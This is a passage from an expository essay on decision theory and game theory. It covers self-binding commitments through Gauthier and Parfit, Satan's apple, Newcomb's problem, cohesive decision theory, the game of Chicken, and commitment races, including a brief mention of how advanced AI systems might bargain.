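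That limit would normally save the man with the coconut. It is less clear that it would if ignoring threats has already given him years of life, because the policy has then gained him more than he will lose by dying. Parfit's 1994 paper replied to an earlier essay of Gauthier's, but his example still seems to work against the policy version. Gauthier admits that his account is incomplete, and that no theory of reasons can guarantee that a person's acts will look best from every point in time.

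### Agreements nobody made

The 1994 essay is about assurances people have actually given. The book offers a broader account of morality, based on a hypothetical bargain. As Mintoff summarises it, people morally ought to do what they would agree to if they bargained rationally, from a fair starting point and with perfect information.

It is much harder to see why a self-interested person should honour an agreement that he never made but would have made. A rule that people should do whatever it would have been rational to commit themselves to in some possible situation is too broad. It would require a man whom no billionaire has ever approached to drink a vial of toxin, because he would have committed himself to drinking it if someone had offered him a million dollars. Gauthier needs a reason why his imagined bargain binds people when others do not, and self-interest alone does not seem to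 provide one.

Gauthier's argument also gives people no reason to be honest with those who cannot read them. A good enough liar can stay a straightforward maximiser, and so can an ordinary liar who deals only with the gullible. In *Morals by agreement* Gauthier relied on the claim that people are too translucent to deceive each other reliably. Parfit notes that Gauthier later gave this up and said that sincere promisers would still do better overall. Parfit asks what they would gain if an insincere promise would have worked just as well. He thinks Gauthier needs his original claim.

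It also doesn't protect people who have little to offer. Constraint is advantageous only if the ratio of p to q is high enough, and the formula for the required ratio divides by u″ − u′, the gain from cooperating. As that gain shrinks, the required ratio grows without limit, and when there is no gain, no skill at reading character is enough. Hume's later farmer could rely on a constrained neighbour to return her help, but if she became too frail to work in his fields, the theory would give him no reason to help her.

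## Satan's apple and whether inability to bind is a fault

Gauthier's cooperators need other people to recognise what they are like. But a person can suffer from being unable to bind herself even when nobody has to trust her and her aims never change. *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, 2004) describes such a case. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one at a time. She may eat whatever she takes, but if she takes infinitely many, she loses her place in the Garden of Eden.

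In Meacham's version, the first piece is half the apple and is worth 1/2 to Eve, the second is worth 1/4, the third 1/8 and so on, so the whole apple is worth 1. Losing her place is worth -10 to her. Satan offers the second piece 30 seconds after the first, the third 15 seconds after that, and so on, so he can make all the offers within two minutes.

### Why Eve takes every piece

When Satan offers the first piece, Eve will go on to take either finitely or infinitely many of the others. She keeps the garden in the first case and loses it in the second, whether or not she takes this piece, so taking it gains her 1/2 either way. The same reasoning applies to the nth piece, which gains her 1/2ⁿ. So she takes them all and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9, although she could have had 0 by refusing them all.

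If she had bound herself at the start to take the first n pieces and no more, she would have had

1/2 + 1/4 + … + 1/2ⁿ = 1 − 1/2ⁿ.

That is 0.875 for three pieces and about 0.999 for ten. No number of pieces is best, because one more is always slightly better. Rubio's *God Meets Satan's Apple* writes the rule "do the best" as choosing the maximum from a set of options. Such a rule cannot be followed here. Arntzenius and colleagues can only advise Eve to take some very large finite number of pieces.

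If the apple had a thousand pieces and Eve lost the garden only by taking all of them, she would refuse the last one. With infinitely many pieces there is no last one, and refusing a single piece never saves her. She could plan to stop after a million, but then the next piece would be worth taking for the same reason as the others.

This assumes that taking one piece doesn't affect whether she takes the others. If she believed that taking the first piece would cause her to take all the others, and that refusing it would cause her to refuse them, she should refuse it.

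An Eve with weak binding does no better than one who knows that she cannot bind herself. She believes she has committed herself to stopping after a million pieces, and expects to end up with almost 1. When the next piece is offered, she finds she is free to take it, and does. If she then resolves to stop after one more, the same thing happens. Her false belief doesn't help her because nobody acts on it, whereas a false belief in his own commitment could help Parfit's hitchhiker because the driver acted on it.

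Partial binding could save Eve, even with a tiny penalty. Suppose she must pay a fine of 0.001 for every piece she takes after the tenth. The eleventh piece is worth about 0.0005 and the later ones even less, so she refuses them all. But a commitment with any constant chance of failure is useless here, a point Arntzenius and colleagues credit to Jamie Dreier. If Eve has an independent one in ten million chance of accepting each piece she meant to refuse, then over infinitely many offers she will, with probability 1, accept infinitely many.

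In some infinite cases, a plain intention is enough without binding. Arntzenius and colleagues imagine Fred, who must say "0" or "1" on infinitely many occasions and wins a prize if he says "1" infinitely often. No single answer affects whether he wins. If intending at the start to always say "1" would make him more likely to win, it would be irrational not to form that intention. Fred never has a reason to abandon it, whereas Eve has a reason to abandon hers at every piece of the apple.

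### Advisors and friends

Arntzenius and colleagues compare Eve's successive choices to those of separate people. They imagine an infinite series of advisors, one for each piece, who all care only about Eve and decide at the same moment in separate cubicles. Advisor 37 cannot influence the others, so he should advise her to take piece 37. Every advisor reasons this way, so Eve takes every piece and loses the garden.

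Unlike the players in the exchange game, the advisors all want the same outcome, but they still cannot cooperate. If advisor 37 thinks the others are like him, refusing his piece would be evidence that they are refusing theirs. An evidential decision theorist would count this as a reason to refuse, but Arntzenius and colleagues do not, because they are causal decision theorists.

They also describe two friends who agree to share whatever they win from a pair of lottery tickets. The first friend will learn what ticket A is worth, and the second will learn what ticket B is worth. Whatever one ticket is worth, the other has a 3/7 chance of being worth twice as much and a 4/7 chance of being worth half as much, except that if one is worth $1, the other is always worth $2. A friend whose ticket is worth $4 therefore expects the other to be worth about $4.57.

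Each friend knows the value of one ticket. For one cent, he can add to their joint winnings the value of the other ticket minus the value of his own. Each expects this to bring them money, so both pay. But the two differences cancel out, so the friends lose two cents between them. Agreeing beforehand not to pay won't prevent this unless the agreement binds them both, because each will still have the same reason to pay once he knows his ticket's value.

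### The authors' verdict

Arntzenius and colleagues accept that rationality requires Eve to take every piece if she cannot bind herself and is sure that no choice influences later ones. But they deny that her inability to bind herself is a defect in her rationality. In their view, people like her are punished "not for their irrationality, but for their inability to self bind".

Arntzenius and colleagues reject the reply that each of Eve's choices is rational but the whole sequence is not. They argue that people face decisions one at a time, and that a rule about whole sequences would give Eve no motive to refuse any particular piece. They think that Eve is beyond criticism if each of her choices is. They still conclude that rational people should welcome the power to bind themselves, and hope they can bind themselves to each other.

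### The Binding Principle

Meacham calls the idea behind this verdict the Binding Principle. Under this principle, a counterintuitive result does not count against a decision theory if it arises only for agents who cannot bind themselves. Arntzenius and colleagues never state the principle, but they confirmed to Meacham that it represents their view. The principle needs an exception for odd rules, such as one requiring people to do what is best if they can bind themselves and what is worst if they cannot.

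To apply the principle to other cases, Meacham defines his first reading of binding more precisely. On this reading, an agent has extra acts that lead straight to the outcomes of her plans. A decision problem consists of an agent's beliefs, her values and the acts available to her at a given moment. A comprehensive strategy selects one available act for every decision problem. The "binding closure" of a decision tree adds one of these extra acts at every fork for each comprehensive strategy. Meacham calls the result a binding tree, and an agent in one can bind herself.

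Eve can originally only take or refuse the piece at her first fork. The binding closure adds infinitely many acts, including ones that lead to 0.875, 0.999 and −9. Since no act is best, Meacham lets standard decision theory permit any act whose value is close enough to the upper limit, here 1. Eve may therefore bind herself to take any sufficiently large finite number of pieces.

She still has to use this power. If she expects to bind herself at the next offer, she loses nothing by taking this piece and waiting. If she reasons this way at every offer, like someone who always plans to start a task tomorrow, she will take the whole apple without ever binding herself.

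### What the principle would excuse

The principle has surprising consequences for Newcomb's problem, which William Newcomb devised and Robert Nozick introduced to philosophers in 1969. A person can take either the first of two boxes or both. The second always contains $1,000. A nearly perfect predictor has put $1 million in the first box if she expected the person to take only that box, and left it empty if she expected the person to take both.

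An evidential decision theorist takes only the first box, because doing so is strong evidence that it contains the million. If the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, people who take one box get $990,000 on average and people who take both get $11,000. A causal decision theorist takes both, because the predictor has already either filled the first box or left it empty, and taking both always brings $1,000 more than taking only the first. Evidential decision theorists ask causal ones why they aren't rich if they are so smart. Causal decision theorists usually answer that the predictor rewards irrationality.

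The philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper gave a further reply, using a version with transparent boxes. The evidential decision theorist can see whether the million is there, so taking one box would give her no new evidence about it. She takes both, the predictor foresees this, and she gets only $1,000. If ending up poorer counts against causal decision theory in the first version, it should also count against evidential decision theory here.

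This reply fails under the Binding Principle. An evidential decision theorist who could bind herself would commit, before seeing inside the boxes, to taking only one, and the predictor would reward her with the million. She does badly only when she cannot bind herself, so the result doesn't count against her theory. But a causal decision theorist can do badly even with the power to bind himself, because he has no reason to use it if the predictor made the prediction before he was born.

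Arntzenius later gave another case against evidential decision theory. The Yankees have a 90 per cent chance of winning each of ten games against the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, while a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the bettor whether he will win it. A causal decision theorist ignores the prediction and bets on the Yankees, for an average total gain of $7. An evidential decision theorist who hears that he will win would rather win $2 than $1, and one who hears that he will lose would rather lose $1 than $2, so he always bets on the Red Sox and loses $7 on average. But he too could avoid the loss if, before hearing any predictions, he bound himself to bet on the Yankees. The Binding Principle thus removes one of Arntzenius's own arguments for causal decision theory.

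It would also excuse theories that don't recommend their own use. Yudkowsky and Soares mention that people commonly expect a correct decision theory to endorse its own use. Causal decision theory fails this test in Eve's case, because by its own standard she would do better following a rule that made her stop after 100 pieces. If she could bind herself, she could get that result without changing theories.

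In another case, the principle favours causal decision theory. Death will wait for a man tomorrow in Damascus or Aleppo, and has chosen the city by reliably predicting where he will go. Whichever city the man chooses, he then has reason to think he would be safer in the other.

In a longer version by Reed Richter, the man starts in the desert halfway between Aleppo and Damascus and decides at each step which way to walk. Either city is an hour away, night falls in five hours, and jackals will eat him if he is still outside then. As he walks toward Aleppo, he becomes more confident that Death is waiting there, so he turns back toward Damascus until the same thing happens. If he follows causal decision theory, he dithers for four hours and then hurries to the nearer city. He can foresee this, and would bind himself to walk to one of the cities if he could.

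### Meacham's objections

Meacham thinks the principle is false, and argues from a similar proposal about chance. If the man could pick a city by tossing a coin whose result Death could not predict, he would have a 50 per cent chance of surviving. Meacham rejects the defence that causal decision theory's trouble in such cases doesn't count against it because it arises only for people who cannot randomise. Giving the man an unpredictable coin puts him in a different and much better situation. It does not show that the theory gave him good advice when he had only two options and almost no hope of survival. Omniscience would help him too, but nobody would excuse a theory's bad results just because they arise only for people who are not omniscient.

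Adding binding acts also changes the case. If Eve complains that following standard decision theory ruined her, telling her that she would have been fine with more options does not answer her complaint.

Meacham accepts a weaker claim, that a theory isn't at fault for a bad result if no theory could avoid it without binding. But some theories can avoid Eve's result. Meacham constructs one, called cohesive decision theory, which tells people to do what they would have bound themselves to do if they could. It values each strategy S by adding up

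c₀(w : S) × u₀(w)

over every way, w, that the world might turn out. Here c₀(w : S) is how likely the agent initially thought w would be if she followed S, and u₀(w) is how much she initially valued it. She then does whatever the best strategy prescribes for her present situation. (Where no strategy is best, one close enough to the limit will do.)

Unlike resolute choice, this requires no willpower, foresight or earlier commitment. The agent still responds to what she learns, because a strategy can prescribe different acts for different evidence. Meacham suggests that the initial beliefs could be those an agent ought to have before seeing any evidence, so that the theory would not depend on what she happened to believe first.

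Cohesive decision theory permits Eve to stop but does not require her to. At each piece she could switch to a strategy of stopping a little later, and so end up taking them all. Resolute choice would require her to stop if she had planned to.

Cohesive decision theory also has drawbacks, as Meacham acknowledges. In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, its evidential form recommends taking one box whatever people see, which could mean choosing an empty box and leaving behind $1,000 they can see. Meacham also describes an alcoholic who enjoys the atmosphere of a bar but believes that she will start drinking if she goes. Standard decision theory recommends staying at home. Cohesive decision theory recommends going, even though she expects to drink once she is there, because her best strategy is to go and not drink. This would be good advice for someone with strong binding, but for the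 alcoholic it is the plan that a weak binder would make.

A defender of Arntzenius and colleagues can also question whether Eve should follow cohesive decision theory. If she refuses piece 1,000,001, she gives up some apple and does nothing to ensure that she refuses the next piece. She has reason to refuse only if she should judge each choice as part of a strategy, which causal decision theorists deny. Meacham's argument therefore won't persuade someone who thinks Eve should follow standard theory at every piece. It does show that her inability to bind herself is not enough to explain her ruin, because another way of choosing could save her without binding herself. Meacham allows that standard decision theory might still be the best theory overall, but thinks its defenders should count Eve's ruin against it.

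### Whether ideal agents can bind themselves

Schwarz has some sympathy for the view that ideally rational agents need the power to bind themselves. He attributes this view to Arntzenius and colleagues, but they say only that the power is useful and that a person can be perfectly rational without it. Schwarz also accepts the proposal that ideal agents need to be able to randomise, which Meacham used as a warning and Schwarz defended in an earlier paper. He therefore thinks the parallel between the two powers counts in favour of binding.

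Meacham's complaint about randomising also applies to binding. People want to know how agents like themselves should choose, and they cannot learn this from advice meant only for agents with the extra power to bind themselves. Decision theorists already imagine agents who never make a mistake in reasoning, but that does not make this further idealisation harmless.

Even if ideal agents can bind themselves, Schwarz does not think they would ever rationally decide to take one box in Newcomb's problem. Those who knew about the problem before the prediction would bind themselves to take one box, and so would have nothing left to decide.

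Some philosophers go further and recommend that people bind themselves in advance to take one box in any Newcomb problem they might face. This would seem to make them richer on average, because people who take one box do better in such problems. Schwarz replies with a case he calls Newcomb's Revenge, in which a person can take either an opaque box or both that box and a transparent one containing $1,000. A demon has investigated what the person would do in Newcomb's original problem. If he would take one box there, the demon has left the opaque box empty, and if he would take both, she has put $1 million in it.

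In this new problem, everyone should take both boxes. Those who would take one box in the original problem get $1,000, and those who would take both get $1,001,000. If the predictions are always right and a person faces each problem once, one-boxers get $1,001,000 in total and two-boxers get $1,002,000. Binding oneself to take one box therefore pays only if the original problem is slightly more likely than its reverse, and Schwarz sees no general reason to think it is.

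A reader of his blog objected that situations like Newcomb's problem are common, while vengeful demons are rare. People constantly judge each other's character before offering trust, as the driver does with Parfit's hitchhiker, and they rarely reward those who would betray it. This is a good reply if the aim is to decide how to live. A gang might recruit only people who would cheat an outsider, but most people looking for a partner want one who keeps agreements.

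Another comment on the post answered that such cases may look common only because the examples assume people care about nothing but money or years in prison. People also care about others and about their own integrity and reputation, so they may have ordinary reasons to cooperate.

A third commenter pointed out that a follower of functional decision theory could take one box in Newcomb's problem and both in the Revenge. A reply on the blog accepted this but said it missed the point, because the demon has already left the opaque box empty for anyone who would take one box in the original problem.

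Schwarz expects defenders of functional decision theory to call the demon unfair, but he thinks she is no less fair than Newcomb's predictor, since both reward a disposition. However, Newcomb's predictor responds to what a person will do with the boxes in front of him, while the demon responds to what he would do in a problem he may never face. This difference matters on Yudkowsky and Soares's view of fairness, which allows rewards only for what people are going to do. It does not change Schwarz's point that whether a disposition benefits someone depends on the situations he is likely to meet.

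### Later arguments about the apple

Philosophers still disagree about whether Eve's ruin shows a fault in her theory, her preferences or neither. Pruss (2022), in *A principle about infinite sequences of decisions*, calls her case perhaps the most vivid of many paradoxes in which someone maximises expected utility at every choice and still ends up badly off. In another post, Pruss suggests treating such cases as a choice between strategies and sticking to the chosen one no matter what. This is binding by willpower, and as Meacham argued, it cannot help an agent who always follows standard theory.

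In *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg*, Bartha, Barker and Hájek (2014) consider what the case means for money-pump arguments. These arguments conclude that certain preferences are irrational because a trader could exploit them. For example, someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A would pay for each trade and end up with the item she started with and less money.

A trader could exploit Eve in a similar way, although her preferences do not go round in a circle. She starts with a plan to take no pieces, and he sells her additions to the plan one piece at a time, each for half of what the piece is worth to her, so every trade looks good. After infinitely many trades she has paid 1/2 and has a plan to take the whole apple, which is worth −9 to her. She would then pay another 1 to return to taking none, and would end up with her original plan but 1.5 poorer. Bartha and colleagues conclude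 that if binding and the other proposed solutions fail, money-pump arguments are invalid, because a trader can exploit someone whose preferences have no obvious defect.

Bales, in *Bad Apples and Broken Ladders*, defends causal decision theory against arguments of this kind. Whatever Eve does, she could have done better, so if choosing a worse sequence than one she could have had made her irrational, she would be irrational even if she stopped after a million pieces. Bales also sees no reason to give her starting point special importance, and so rejects the weaker requirement that she at least not end up worse off than she began. But this defence leaves out how much worse off she is than she could have been. If she stops after a million pieces, she misses a minute amount of apple, while if she takes them all, she ends up almost 10 units below what she could have had.

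Eve's case involves infinitely many offers, but Gallow's *Escaping the Cycle* describes a similar loss with only two choices. A player asks an assistant to fetch one of three boxes, A, B or C. A predictor who is right 80 per cent of the time has already predicted which box she will end up with. If he predicted A, he put $100 in B and a bill for $100 in C. If he predicted B, he put the $100 in C and the bill in A. If he predicted C, he put the $100 in A and the bill in B. Before leaving, the assistant gives her one chance to pay $60 to switch from A to B, from B to C or from C to A.

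Suppose she has named A. If she keeps it, the predictor probably foresaw this and put $100 in B. If she switches to B, he probably foresaw that and put the bill in A. Either way, B is worth $70 more than A on average, so a causal decision theorist pays $60 to switch. She would also have paid to switch if she had first named B or C, and she can foresee this. The box she ends up with brings her $0 on average, so she loses the $60. She could have had the same box for free by naming it first and refusing to switch.

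Gallow advises causal decision theorists to accept this loss as an "intrapersonal tragedy of the commons". People who share a pasture can ruin it even though each makes a rational choice about how many animals to graze. A person who cannot bind herself is like a series of people who cannot coordinate, so Gallow does not count her loss as evidence of irrationality. The comparison explains how she loses the money, but Meacham would still ask why she should follow a theory that makes her pay when another would not. Gallow allows that causal decision theorists could avoid the loss by holding that rationality requires people to form the best plan at the start and keep to it.

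## The game of Chicken, when both sides can bind

Hume's farmers lost their harvests and Eve lost the garden because they could not bind themselves, but in the game of Chicken, being able to do so can also make people lose. Two drivers, Anna and Ben, speed towards each other down the middle of a road, and whoever swerves is the "chicken". The table gives Anna's payoff first.

| | Ben swerves | Ben goes straight |
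|---|---|---|
| Anna swerves | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Anna goes straight | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

Each driver wants to go straight if the other swerves, and to swerve if the other goes straight. Neither can opt out of the game, because refusing to play against an insistent opponent amounts to swerving, as *Elements of Game Theory* (2015) points out.

The game has two unequal equilibria, in which one driver goes straight and the other swerves, but the payoffs don't determine whether Anna or Ben should yield. In a third equilibrium, both choose at random with the same probabilities. Let p be the chance that Ben swerves. Anna gets 3p + (1 − p) = 1 + 2p on average by swerving and 4p by going straight. She is indifferent when these are equal, at p = 1/2, and the same holds for Ben. Each then gets 2 on average, and they crash one time in four.

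### Throwing away the steering wheel

Now suppose Anna throws her steering wheel out of the window while Ben watches. He can get 1 by swerving or 0 by going straight, so he swerves and she gets 4. Ben loses because he can still turn, which is the kind of weakness Schelling had in mind when he wrote that in bargaining "freedom may be freedom to capitulate".

Anna's move has to be irrevocable. If she had a spare wheel under the seat, Ben could keep going and expect her to use it, since she too prefers 1 to 0. He also has to see what she has done. In the film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet Union builds a machine that will answer any nuclear attack by destroying all life, but delays announcing it, so the machine deters nobody. Anna also has to act first. If Ben has already thrown out his wheel, throwing out hers gets her 0, when she could have swerved and got 1.

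A spoken threat to go straight is weaker than getting rid of the steering wheel, which leaves Anna no choice. If Ben ignores the threat, she still has to choose between swerving and crashing, and under Gauthier's original test, carrying out the threat would be irrational.

The risk of a crash may be enough to make Ben swerve. Suppose her steering will jam with probability x, and otherwise she can wait to see what Ben does and swerve if she has to. Ben gets 1 by swerving and 4(1 − x) on average by going straight, so he swerves if x is above 3/4. If x is just above 3/4 and he turns out to have no steering wheel, she still has almost one chance in four of getting out of his way. Strategists call this deliberate use of shared risk "brinkmanship".

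*Commitment and Observability in Games* (1995) reports that the advantage of moving first disappears when the other player's view of the first move is even slightly unreliable. If Ben is certain that Anna will keep her wheel and swerve, he will dismiss a glimpse of a wheel flying past as a trick of the light and drive straight on. She can foresee this, so she keeps the wheel and swerves, as he expected. The argument depends on his certainty. If he had real doubts about her plans, a fairly clear view of the wheel would be good evidence, and he should swerve once he thinks it more likely than not that she will go straight.

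### When both drivers can bind

Suppose both cars have removable steering wheels. Anna and Ben decide at the same moment, without seeing each other, whether to throw theirs away. Then each sees what the other did. If only one is bound, the other swerves. If both are bound, they crash. If neither is bound, they play the original game, choosing at random as before, and get 2 each on average.

Let q be the chance that Ben binds himself. If Anna binds herself, she gets 0 when he has done the same and 4 when he hasn't, an average of 4(1 − q). If she doesn't, she gets 1 when he is bound and 2 when he isn't, an average of q + 2(1 − q) = 2 − q. She is indifferent when

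4 − 4q = 2 − q, or q = 2/3.

In the symmetric equilibrium, then, each driver binds with probability 2/3 and gets 2 − 2/3 = 4/3 on average. Both are bound 4/9 of the time and crash. Neither is bound 1/9 of the time, and they crash in a quarter of those cases. The total is

4/9 + (1/9 × 1/4) = 16/36 + 1/36 = 17/36.

Without the power to bind, they crashed 9 times in 36 and got 2 each. (Binding oneself to swerve is no help, because the other driver would go straight and leave only 1.)

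Unequal equilibria exist here too. If Ben is sure that Anna will throw away her wheel, he keeps his and gets 1, while she gets 4. Nobody crashes, but both have to know beforehand who will yield. A coin toss they both watch would settle this without any binding. If Anna goes straight on heads and Ben on tails, each gets 2.5 on average, and neither gains by ignoring the coin once it has landed.

The next table shows what each driver can expect, depending on who has a removable wheel. It assumes that the drivers play the symmetric equilibrium when both or neither has one, and that if only one driver can bind, that driver does.

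| | Ben can bind | Ben cannot bind |
|---|---|---|
| Anna can bind | 4/3, 4/3 | 4, 1 |
| Anna cannot bind | 1, 4 | 2, 2 |

These payoffs form a Prisoner's Dilemma. Anna and Ben are each better off being able to bind themselves, whether or not the other can, but both do worse when both can than when neither can. Each would pay for a removable wheel, and both would gain from a law against such wheels. *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) describes a similar effect that the economists Jackson and Wilkie found when players can commit to paying each other for particular outcomes. Even a game that had an efficient equilibrium can end up with inefficient ones, because each player uses the power to change the game in her own favor.

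A worse crash makes drivers more careful but doesn't remove the problem. If a crash gives each driver −10 instead of 0, drivers who can't bind crash once in 144 meetings and average about 2.83. Drivers who can bind do so only about one time in ten, but they crash about twice as often and average 2.66.

### Games with a commitment stage

Chicken is a bad case for binding, but economists have also studied more generally what happens when players can restrict themselves before a game starts. *Commitment games* (Renou, 2009) studies two-stage games in which players first commit to some of their strategies and then play using only those. *Commitment games revisited* (Ishii, 2022) illustrates this set-up with a game in which one player is always tempted to choose b over a, and the other wants to match her choice. Without commitments, both choose b and get 1. If she rules out b, he chooses a, and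 both get 2.

The second mover's commitment worked this way in the exchange game, but here success isn't guaranteed. If each player expects the other to rule out a, doing the same is a best reply, and they stay at 1. Ishii explains that any equilibrium in which nobody randomises can survive a commitment stage in this way.

In the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, both players are tempted to defect, and *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) notes that no unilateral commitment leads them to cooperate. Commitments that depend on each other can solve this if each player can check the other's. Repetition can also solve it in some cases. Renou shows that the power to commit can lead to efficiency even when players repeat the dilemma a known number of times, where backward induction would otherwise rule out cooperation.

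Players may also want to give up only part of their freedom. In *Bilateral commitment*, Bade, Haeringer and Renou (2009) let each of two players rule out part of a continuous range of actions. They found that in some games this lets the players reach outcomes that both prefer to every equilibrium of the original game. An earlier version, Bade, Haeringer and Renou (2006), gives the example of two countries that keep their taxes on capital low to attract investment from each other, and so raise too little for public services. If one binds itself to a higher rate, the other's best response is to raise its own rate too, but by less. Both gain, but the country that follows gains more, so neither hurries to commit first, unlike in Chicken.

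Bade and colleagues prove that even outcomes reached in this way are almost never efficient, meaning that some other outcome would make one player better off without hurting the other. Whatever the two players commit to, at least one ends up making a best reply to the other's action. A small change in that player's action would barely hurt him and could help the other, but he has no reason to make it.

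They also identify a large class of games in which partial commitments add nothing. In these games, each player's payoff moves in only one direction as the other's action increases, and so does each player's best reply. Partial commitments can then make both players better off than in the original equilibrium only if letting one player move first would already have done so. Outside this class, a partial commitment can protect a player by limiting how far the other can move his action. In one of their examples, the second player could commit to an action that would drive the first player's action, and his payoff, down to 0. The first player prevents this by ruling out any action below 8/9. His payoff rises from 1.33 in the original equilibrium to 1.78, and hers rises from −19.52 to −17.79.

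The power to commit does more good when the players' interests coincide. *Commitment robust equilibria and endogenous timing* (van Damme and Hurkens, 1993) gives an example in which two players each get 2 if they both choose the first option, 1 if they both choose the second and nothing if they fail to match. In the equilibrium where they randomise, they average 2/3 each. When each can also decide whether to move early or wait and respond, the same kind of equilibrium gives them 14/15. In Chicken, that change lowered the average from 2 to 4/3. But the players can still end up with 1 each if both commit early to the second option because each expects the other to.

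*Coordinating by Not Committing* (Dutta and Ishii, 2013) removes this trap by assuming that each commitment slightly lowers the payoff of the player who makes it, and that players can give up the power to make further commitments. Only the best outcome then survives in games like van Damme and Hurkens's example. The same is true in the stag hunt, where two hunters do best by hunting a stag together but either can safely catch a hare alone. Players need not bind themselves to reach this outcome, because a player who could have forced it by committing, and didn't, evidently expects to get it anyway.

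Chicken has no best outcome that is also an equilibrium. Dutta and Ishii prove that players who don't randomise over their commitments cannot end up in an outcome where only one of them plays his part in an equilibrium of the original game. In Chicken this excludes both the crash and the outcome where both drivers swerve. If one driver ruled out going straight, the other would have a reason to go straight. One of them has to yield, but the theorem doesn't determine which.

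The number of rounds of commitment can also matter. In the continuous games of Bade and colleagues, adding rounds changes nothing, but Ishii constructs a game with five options for each player in which it raises payoffs. The only equilibrium without commitments gives each player a payoff of 1. One round of commitment raises this to 2 each, or to averages of 5 and 3 if the players randomise over what to rule out. With four rounds they can reach 9 and 10, because each player rules out a tempting option only after seeing the other do the same.

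All these commitments are unbreakable, but Dutta (2024) models bargainers with partial binding, who can back down from a demand if they accept a penalty. They either make compatible demands and agree at once, or make incompatible ones and lose time until one of them accepts the penalty and concedes. As the penalty becomes extremely large, the equilibria that survive renegotiation converge on a single efficient agreement, so strong commitment power on both sides need not lead to conflict.

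### The race to commit first

The drivers in the worked example had to bind at the same moment. If they could choose when to bind, each would want to go first. People who study how advanced AI systems might bargain with each other call this a commitment race. It is relevant to such systems because they might predict one another closely and be able to bind themselves by modifying their own programs.

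Ben could avoid crashing by waiting to find out whether Anna has bound herself, and going straight only if she hasn't. But if Anna knows his plan, she will bind herself to go straight, and he will yield, giving her 4. He would therefore rather bind himself before he learns anything about her. He may not even want to think about her too carefully, because working out that she has probably bound herself would give him the same reason to yield as seeing it. Anna can reason in the same way, and if they both bind themselves without knowing what the other has done, they crash.

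A driver's incentive to bind early depends on the share s of other drivers he believes have already locked their steering. Suppose the rest swerve for a locked driver but go straight at one they know is waiting. Waiting then always yields 1, while binding early yields an expected 4(1 − s), which is more than 1 when s is below 3/4. A driver who believes half the others are locked expects 2 from binding, so he binds. If every driver starts with that belief and acts on it, all of them are locked and every meeting ends in a crash.

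A driver who binds himself early can't act on anything he could have learned about his opponent. If he could secretly check each opponent first, he would bind himself against those who are not bound and swerve for the rest. That would bring him 4(1 − s) + s, or 2.5 when s is one half. But the gain depends on secrecy, because opponents who knew he checked first would know that he yields to anyone who is bound.

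Van Damme and Hurkens examine the same trade-off in general and find that an equilibrium in which players randomise stops being an equilibrium once they can move early, if either player would gain by going first. In Chicken, both players would gain. If Anna expected Ben to choose early by tossing a coin, she would wait and respond to the result. But if she waits, Ben does better by going straight than by tossing a coin.

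Updateless decision theory does not avoid the race. An agent that follows it, like the hitchhiker who pays, acts on the policy that looked best before it had observed anything. Two such agents each want to settle on a policy before the other's policy can influence their own, and what they settle on depends on what they happened to believe at the start. If an agent stops learning in order to protect its bargaining position, it also can't correct its mistakes. It could ignore only the information that would weaken its position, but it has to know something about that information to identify it.

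Some decision theorists reply that only a foolish agent gives way because someone else bound himself first. Suppose two people are dividing $10, and one insists on $6 when the other thinks $5 is fair. If the other accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6, demanding $6 earns slightly less on average than asking for the fair $5. In Chicken, Ben could likewise treat 3 each as fair and swerve slightly less than three times in four when Anna has locked her wheel. Anna would then average less than 3 by locking it.

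This deters Anna only if she learns of the policy before she binds herself, and responds to it. If she has already bound herself, they crash about one time in four. Ben's policy is also an early commitment, and Anna may have made a similar one based on a different idea of what is fair. If two people each think that $6 of the $10 is rightly theirs, each will accept the other's demand less than two times in three, even though neither is trying to exploit anyone.

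A more hopeful reply is that bullying works only when enough people give in to it. In the example, binding early stops being worthwhile once three quarters of opponents refuse to yield. People grow up with norms of fairness and dislike being pushed around, and most societies function despite occasional fights. Agents who understood the danger might also delay thinking about their rivals until they knew enough about bargaining to choose commitments they wouldn't regret. These are reasons to expect fewer crashes, but nobody has yet turned them into a general rule for when to commit and what to learn first.

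Exceptions are also hard to write. Ben might commit to going straight unless Anna's steering has failed. That exception would save them both if her steering did fail, but it would also give her a reason to fake a failure.

### A driver who only thinks the wheel is locked

In the exchange game, a weak binder who won the first mover's trust left her with nothing, because he then had to keep his promise and failed to. In Chicken, a weak binder may never have to carry out his commitment. Suppose Anna wrongly believes that she has locked her steering. Ben sees her conviction and swerves. She gets 4, and neither finds out that the lock was broken.

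If Ben keeps coming, perhaps because he also thinks he is locked, Anna may try the wheel in panic and find that it turns. Because she was wrong about being locked, she can still save them both. Suppose both drivers are weak binders who try to bind themselves two times in three, as strong binders would, and who discover that they can still turn in time to play the original game. When both have tried to bind, they crash a quarter of the time. Overall they crash 5 times in 36, compared with 17 in 36 for strong binders and 9 in 36 for drivers with no binding, and each averages 20/9, or about 2.2. They do better than either group because the other driver yields when only one falsely believes he is locked, and both can still turn when both believe it. If they were so convinced that they never tried the wheel, they would crash as often as strong binders.

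*Elements of Game Theory* describes Chicken as perhaps the simplest game in which a player's past behaviour matters so much for predicting what will happen. Once other drivers have seen Anna turn a wheel she had sworn was locked, they go straight at her in later games, and she gets 1 each time. If she goes straight instead and survives the crash, they might swerve for her from then on. If they do, and d is her weight on the future, as with Hume's farmers, going straight is worth 4d/(1 − d) and swerving is worth 1 + d/(1 − d), so going straight is better if d is above 1/4. A driver who gives the future that much weight has a reason to protect her reputation by going straight, even after she finds that the wheel turns. If Ben does the same, they crash even though both could have swerved.

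## Programs that can read each other's code

Two drivers who both throw away their steering wheels crash because neither commitment depends on the other. Commitments that do depend on each other are surprisingly hard to state. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of two shops that each advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices can satisfy both advertisements. If two players in a Prisoner's Dilemma each promise to do whatever the other does, they can keep their promises either by both cooperating or by both defecting. If one promises to match the other's move and the other promises to do the opposite, they can't both keep their promises.

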